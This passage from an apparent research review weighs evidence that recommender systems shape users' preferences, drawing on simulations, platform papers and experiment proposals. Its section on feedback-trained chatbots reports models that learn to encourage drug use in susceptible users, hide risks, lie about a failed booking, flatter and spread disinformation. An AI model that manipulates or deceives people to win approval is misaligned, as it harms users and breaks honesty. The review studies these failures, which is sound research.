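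Other researchers use language models to simulate the users. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games, with initial profiles based on real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 cycles, every simulated shopper picked one item from a list, and the recommender retrained on the choices. The language model periodically rewrote each shopper's profile based on their choices. Generative recommenders, which produce an item as a sequence of codes much as a language model produces words, kept each shopper's feed broader than older recommenders did, and different shoppers' feeds became alike more slowly. In this design, a language model replaces a hand-written equation for how tastes change, but it may be no more accurate. Yang and colleagues measure what users see, but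 do not test whether a recommender gains by narrowing it.

Experiments that train chatbots on user feedback come closer to testing incentives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs, and some rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

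Here the model exploits people who are already susceptible. The users want encouragement before the conversation starts, and the conversation ends after a single reply, so the model cannot benefit from any later change in them. The same applies to a setting in which the model learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

In two other settings the model did influence users. In the first, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the model learned to leave out the risks so that more of them would try it. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it has the structure of Russell's argument, in which the learner changes what a person does now to get more reward later. In the second setting, the model had failed to book a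 ticket and learned to lie about it. When the researchers filtered such lies out of the training data, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write social media posts that 20 simulated readers would prefer. After one form of training, the Qwen model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. The Llama model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, so gaining approval did not always come with more disinformation. The readers had fixed personalities and carried nothing over from one post to the next, so the models could not change them.

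Exploitation of feedback also occurs outside simulations. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups favors flattery. The chatbot's developers judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and now use them only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

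None of this required a long horizon. Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harmful behavior when they extended the horizon from one or two steps to as many as ten, which they attribute to unstable training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with a chatbot in simulated dialogues. Training it directly for predicted long-term retention raised that prediction less than half as much as training it on a mixture of more immediate signals. But rewarding only the length of users' messages, an immediate signal, made the simulated users more distressed and led them to ruminate.

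## Evidence from real platforms and the critics' case

Whether Russell's explanation fits real platforms depends first on how far ahead their recommenders optimize. Companies have published enough to partly answer this. Some recommenders optimize for outcomes beyond the next click, usually hours or days ahead and often in only one part of a larger system.

### Recommenders that look past the next click

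By 2018, Facebook was using reinforcement learning to decide which push notifications to send. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes the system, which replaced one that predicted clicks and other responses and combined the predictions into a score. For each notification, the new system estimates the long-term value of sending it and of dropping it, and sends it if the difference is large enough. The system receives a reward when the person is active on Facebook and a penalty for every notification sent. Activity rose significantly for the types of notification it took over. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data.

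A commenter on Freitas-Groff's question, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, became more worried after reading the Facebook paper, but noted that a myopic method might have worked as well. Before training, Facebook's software checks whether the system's actions change any feature of the situation that also predicts reward. If they don't, looking ahead brings no benefit over a myopic method. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this is close to checking for an incentive to influence the situation. However, the feature could be something other than an opinion, such as how recently the person last opened the app, and Gauci and colleagues don't list the features they used.

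YouTube's systems are closer to Russell's example because they choose videos. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that used REINFORCE, the algorithm from the second unit test, to pick candidates from millions of videos. It credited each recommendation with rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours. The system was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked the results. In one experiment, a correction for showing several videos at once increased viewing time by 0.85%. Both versions in the experiment used the same reward, so the gain is not evidence that looking ahead increases viewing time.

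Chen and colleagues also made a simplification that limits what the system can plan. The system learns from what happened after earlier recommenders showed a video, without adjusting for how its own later choices would differ. If a video makes people more likely to click on similar videos, the system gives it credit for those later clicks only when earlier recommenders went on to show similar videos. This makes it harder to learn a strategy such as annoying left-wing users first and benefiting later, though the system might still build one up gradually as it retrains on its own recommendations.

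Around 2019, YouTube's main ranking system was still myopic, considering only immediate engagement. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test of that system against a recommender that maximized engagement over several days. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that YouTube had since launched a long-horizon ranking system on its Watch, Home and Shorts pages. The new system ranks a video partly by how much more future reward YouTube expects if the user clicks on it than if the user leaves the page. The reward measures satisfaction with the videos watched, so the system is not quite Russell's click-maximizer. The first version improved YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04% to 0.38%. The old and new systems differed in more than their horizon, so the longer horizon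 may not have caused this small gain.

Other companies optimize for long-term use indirectly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that Pinterest cannot easily train on whether users return, because returns are rare, come late and are hard to trace to one recommendation. They looked instead for behavior within a session that predicts how often people use Pinterest later. Saving items, following long chains of related items and engaging deeply with varied subjects predicted more frequent use. Light browsing across many subjects predicted less frequent use, once they controlled for how much each user had seen. Pinterest now trains on signals of this kind in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

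A supervised model whose labels record what users did later in the session is not myopic, which blurs the line between supervised and reinforcement learning. The Pinterest findings are also evidence against the idea that users with narrow interests are the most profitable, since deep interest in several subjects was among the best predictors of whether a user would return.

Netflix also uses proxies for long-term satisfaction. In *GenPage* (2026), a show watched in one night earns a higher reward than a film watched for ten minutes. *GenRec* (2026), also from Netflix, lists too much binge-watching at the expense of discovery among the faults a recommender might develop, and gives more weight to kinds of engagement associated with good long-term outcomes. The first paper treats binge-watching as a sign of satisfaction and the second treats it as a possible problem, so the meaning of "long-term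 satisfaction" depends heavily on what the company decides to count.

Recommenders typically optimize immediate feedback, according to *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that some deployed systems trained by reinforcement learning, such as OneRec, learn to agree with a model that scores items rather than to maximize long-term reward. So a recommender trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily have the incentive Russell describes. Even a recommender that optimizes over a long horizon may not find the best strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that reinforcement learning algorithms can settle on inferior policies without any sign that something is wrong.

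Meta has tested a recommender that plans a very short way ahead. Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026), in *LIGE-GR*, report that many industrial systems still score each item separately. Their system builds a list of about ten videos, accounting for how each affects the appeal of the next and whether the user will keep watching. It increased time spent by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. But it plans only to the end of the list, so it gives a video no credit for changing what the user clicks on next week.

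X published code for its feed in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes a system that ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that releasing part of the code will make clear how the feed works. Even a complete ranking formula would not show how a company chooses between versions of it, and that choice could matter as much as the formula.

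### Choosing between versions

A myopic recommender could still come to change users if the company chose between versions in a way that rewarded this, as population-based training (PBT) did in the unit tests. Companies do choose in ways that could have this effect. Wu and colleagues report that Meta, Pinterest and Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, combine predictions of user behavior in a formula and search automatically for the weights that work best. YouTube found its previous ranking formula through such a search, and its engineers set some of the new system's weights using live experiments.

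These experiments can be long and very large. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest test that ran for two months in 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. The new version, which accounted for predicted return visits, raised clicks on those visits by roughly 1% and the number of active users by about 0.1%. A test that can detect such small differences could also detect a small benefit from changing users.

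The usual A/B test is also the opposite of context swapping. Each user stays with one version throughout, so a version that makes its users click more in the second month is credited with the increase. A company could rotate users between versions, but it would then lose much of its ability to measure long-term effects, which is the purpose of running long tests.

In other respects, this selection is much weaker than PBT. PBT can compare learners after every few steps and copies everything the best ones have learned. A company compares versions over days or months, and its engineers design most of the differences between them. An automatic search may weight comments more heavily than likes, which might favor posts that change people. But adjusting a few weights cannot select a particular video for its effect on a particular kind of user.

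The published results do not establish that selection has favored versions that change users. Return visits and time spent can rise without any change in people's preferences, because a version serves their existing tastes better or because it keeps people who would otherwise have left (covariate shift).

### What experiments on attitudes can test

Researchers outside the companies have run experiments that vary what users see and then compare their political attitudes, on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and more recently on YouTube and X. These experiments can test Russell's first premise, that recommendations change preferences, and part of his last, that the resulting users are more extreme.

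The platform studies cannot test Russell's explanation of why a feed would polarize people. Carroll and colleagues found in simulation that myopic recommenders also shift preferences, so a feed may polarize people without having an incentive to do so. Polarization is also different from predictability, so an experiment would have to measure both to connect them.

Timing also limits the conclusions. If the participants have used a platform for years, changing their feed for a few weeks mainly tests whether past effects wear off. Finding no difference would be good evidence against a rapid effect, but weak evidence against one that takes years to build up or fade. Effects that spread between people are even harder to detect, because users in the control group may talk to users in the treatment group and read what they post.

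### The simpler explanation

In the discussion of Freitas-Groff's question, one commenter asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one, in which a recommender that maximizes clicks shows people extreme political content because they click on it. They may then become more extreme and click on more of it, which leads the recommender to show them still more. A myopic recommender is enough to produce this cycle, and Freitas-Groff agreed that the simpler explanation was the better default.

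Another commenter replied that it does not matter whether a recommender intends to radicalize anyone. Training selects the model with the lowest loss, and if changing users is a good way to lower the loss, training may select a model that does so. This answers the objection that Russell attributes human motives to software. But it assumes that changing users lowers the loss, which can be true for long-horizon learners and for outer loops that compare later results, but not for a model trained only to predict already recorded clicks.

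The first commenter then restated the objection without mentioning intentions, asking whether training would still select a recommender that showed as much extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme content also gets immediate clicks. If so, the change in users does not help explain the recommender's behavior, even if the change is real and harmful.

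A third possibility is that the media cause most of the change in people's views. One participant argued that news channels already change people's views, so a recommender that sends people to those channels will too. Freitas-Groff replied that news probably changes people through long exposure. A recommender would have to suggest many such videos to have that effect, and clicks on them would affect its score far more than any later change in the user.

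That reply is weaker than it looks, because when two videos have nearly equal immediate appeal, very small later effects can determine which is better to show. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of clicking on one video and a 39.9% chance of clicking on another. Showing the second loses 0.001 clicks on average. But if showing it also raises the chance of a click by 0.01 percentage points on each of the next 20 showings, it gains 0.002 clicks, so a perfect long-horizon learner would choose it.

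However, no real learner is perfect, and detecting a change this small takes nearly 400 million observations in each of the two groups compared. A large platform has that much data in total, but not for each pair of videos and each kind of user. It would have to learn from broad patterns, such as the later behavior of everyone who watches a certain type of video. Long-horizon training is therefore most likely to exploit common and fairly large effects, which are also the ones experiments should find most easily.

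### Evidence and credibility

Scott Alexander raised a different objection in his Slate Star Codex review of Russell's book, arguing that claims about present harm went further than the studies did. He cited research that found social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism, and studies that found YouTube's algorithm did not tend to radicalize viewers and might even have moderated them. He acknowledged that correlational evidence is weak and that YouTube's earlier algorithms, which the studies did not cover, may have been worse.

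These findings count against Russell's claims about political consequences, such as the resurgence of fascism. They provide little evidence about whether recommenders make people more predictable, which his mechanism depends on.

Alexander also worried that if AI researchers endorse every current panic about AI and some prove unfounded, the public may ignore them when they warn about more dangerous systems. He partly answered his own worry by doubting that society punishes people for being wrong. A commenter on the review argued that accuracy matters regardless of reputation, because readers need to know what the evidence is to judge for themselves.

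Alexander granted that "a careful reading reveals Russell appreciates most of these objections", but thought a less careful reader would miss this. Russell's later statements have a similar problem, since he was cautious in his 2022 podcast but left that caution out of his December 2023 statement to the Senate.

Russell can fairly reply that companies hold the data that would settle the question, so a lack of proof is not evidence of safety. People also don't need proof of harm to worry about it or demand access to the data. But the companies' secrecy and the money they make from attention are only good reasons to look for an effect, and neither shows that one exists. A plausible story about how billions of people respond to a feed is weak evidence too, since it is just as easy to tell one in which they get bored and leave.

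### Tests that would separate the explanations

Freitas-Groff proposed an experiment that measures predictability directly. One group of people would use a recommender and another would not. The researchers would then put both groups in the same environment and check whether the first group had become more predictable. He expected to find no difference, and thought this result would be interesting only if the experiment used a real platform's algorithm and data on the platform's scale.

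A commenter pointed out that this design would not reveal why the recommender had changed anyone. Under the simpler explanation, users could also become more predictable, as a side effect of seeing what they click on. A better design would add a third group whose recommender was myopic but otherwise identical. Russell's mechanism would gain support if the long-horizon recommender made users more predictable than the myopic one did. YouTube's 2019 test already compared these two kinds of recommender. For a similar test to address Russell's claim, the company would afterwards have to show both groups the same randomly chosen videos, then measure how often they clicked and how accurately a newly trained model could predict those clicks.

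Freitas-Groff noted that his experiment does not separate changed preferences from new information, such as discovering a channel. Introducing both groups to the same channels before the final measurement would reduce this problem but not remove it.

The commenter suggested instead giving the recommender a choice between two items. Users are likely to click on the first. They are less likely to click on the second, but those who do become more polarized. To test Russell's claim, the second item must also increase later clicks, because polarization alone doesn't increase the reward of a recommender that maximizes clicks. A myopic recommender would then choose the first item, while a long-horizon one might learn to choose the second.

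The commenter was not sure that such items exist, but a platform could look for them. Wu and colleagues write that YouTube's system occasionally moves a randomly chosen video to the top of the list. The company could estimate how a single recommendation affects later behavior by comparing what people do after seeing one of these videos with what similar people do after seeing the usual one. If it found videos that lose clicks now and gain them later, it could retrain the recommender with the discount factor set to 0. If those videos then fell in the ranking, the later clicks were part of the reason the original recommender had favored them. The company would still need surveys to establish whether the viewers' preferences had changed.
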